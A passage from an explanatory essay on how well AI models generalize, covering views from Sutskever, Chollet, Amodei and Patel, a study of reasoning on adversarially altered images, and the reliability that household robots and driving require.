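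Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview that models generalize far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever argued that today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

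François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, makes a similar point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By that standard, a high score reached through unlimited practice reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data. Later ARC-AGI scores show that models can master puzzles designed to resist this approach, but they don't show how much of the gain came from practice on similar material.

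Amodei accepts that people learn from far less data and calls this a puzzle, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning, because a language model starts from random numbers while a human brain starts with structure from evolution. Once trained, a model can also learn from whatever it reads during a task. Current models can take in about a million tokens at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read. He says that at Anthropic, Claude can read a company's code and immediately know much of what a new programmer would take months to learn. In February 2026, he thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, but he expected enormous economic effects even without it.

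Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code already records most of what a newcomer needs. He has tried using language models to choose clips from his interviews. He says they do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't coach them over several months as he would an employee. The same limit was far tighter for the robot he saw in 2025, which had only about one second of memory. It could turn an inside-out pair of shorts the right way out, but it could not remember that its gripper had been slipping all morning. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that longer memory can make a large difference, though the benchmark's tasks were games with a clear record of every move.

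Longer reasoning is another way to adapt without new training. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps vision-language models label 200 photographs that an attacker had altered slightly to fool such models. The paper compared three related models, one each with no, light and heavy training on altered images. Each model chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

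| Training on altered images | Ordinary photos, immediate answer | Ordinary photos, with reasoning | Altered photos, immediate answer | Altered photos, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped all three models with ordinary photographs. With altered photographs, only the two models that had trained on such images made gains that were statistically significant under the researchers' strict test. Two much larger models without that training gained 0.5 and 5 points on a harder version with 1,000 labels, but neither gain was significant under that test. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps more when training has covered the parts that make up the unfamiliar input.

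One of their examples shows how this might work, since reasoning can't recover a detail that a vision encoder has garbled. A model whose encoder had trained on altered images mentioned a weevil's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and described it as absent, and the model then misidentified the animal.

The conclusion is stronger than the table justifies. The untrained model still gained 6.5 points, compared with 9.5 for the lightly trained one, and 200 photographs are too few to establish that those gains differ. The extra training also made the robust models worse at ordinary photographs. The researchers did find the same pattern in several other experiments, mostly on small models.

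### Where the camps divide

Much of the optimism about data assumes that new situations consist of familiar parts. Six features that can each take ten values have a million possible combinations. If the features contribute independently, as colour and shape did in the best case for image networks, 55 well-chosen examples can be enough to determine the result for every combination. If a system has to learn each combination separately, it may need closer to a million. Levine's robot with the extra T-shirt suggests that large policies can combine familiar parts to some extent. But the rings that defeat KataGo are made of ordinary stones under ordinary rules, so familiar parts aren't always enough.

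The parts also have to be in the data, and how feasible it is to gather them depends on the field. A program can generate millions of puzzles and Figure can pay people to film their chores, but nobody can produce a few hundred more record-breaking cyclones to train on. Amodei is less certain about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, because training needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. He says skill already carries over to these from checkable tasks, but acknowledges that it might not do so completely.

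That uncertainty extends to every claim about general-purpose systems. If practice at folding makes a robot better at loading a dishwasher, each new chore should require less new data than the last. If it doesn't, developers have to collect data on the rare cases of every chore separately, and they face Goldberg's data gap each time. Physical Intelligence's results suggest some carry-over, since recordings from other robots and rooms improved the performance of its wheeled robots. Sutskever's example of the programming student shows that a system can excel at one task while carrying very little over to others.

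People who agree on all of this can still reach opposite conclusions if they have different uses in mind. A laundry can work with a robot that folds 99.5% of towels. Patel puts the human standard for driving at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. If each mile counts as one attempt, that is a success rate of 99.99975%, a little over three nines more than the laundry needs. By Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years, closing that gap would take another five to eight years. Levine is optimistic about household robots partly because most chores don't require that much reliability. He says a parent might let a child wash the dishes alone but wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive alone.
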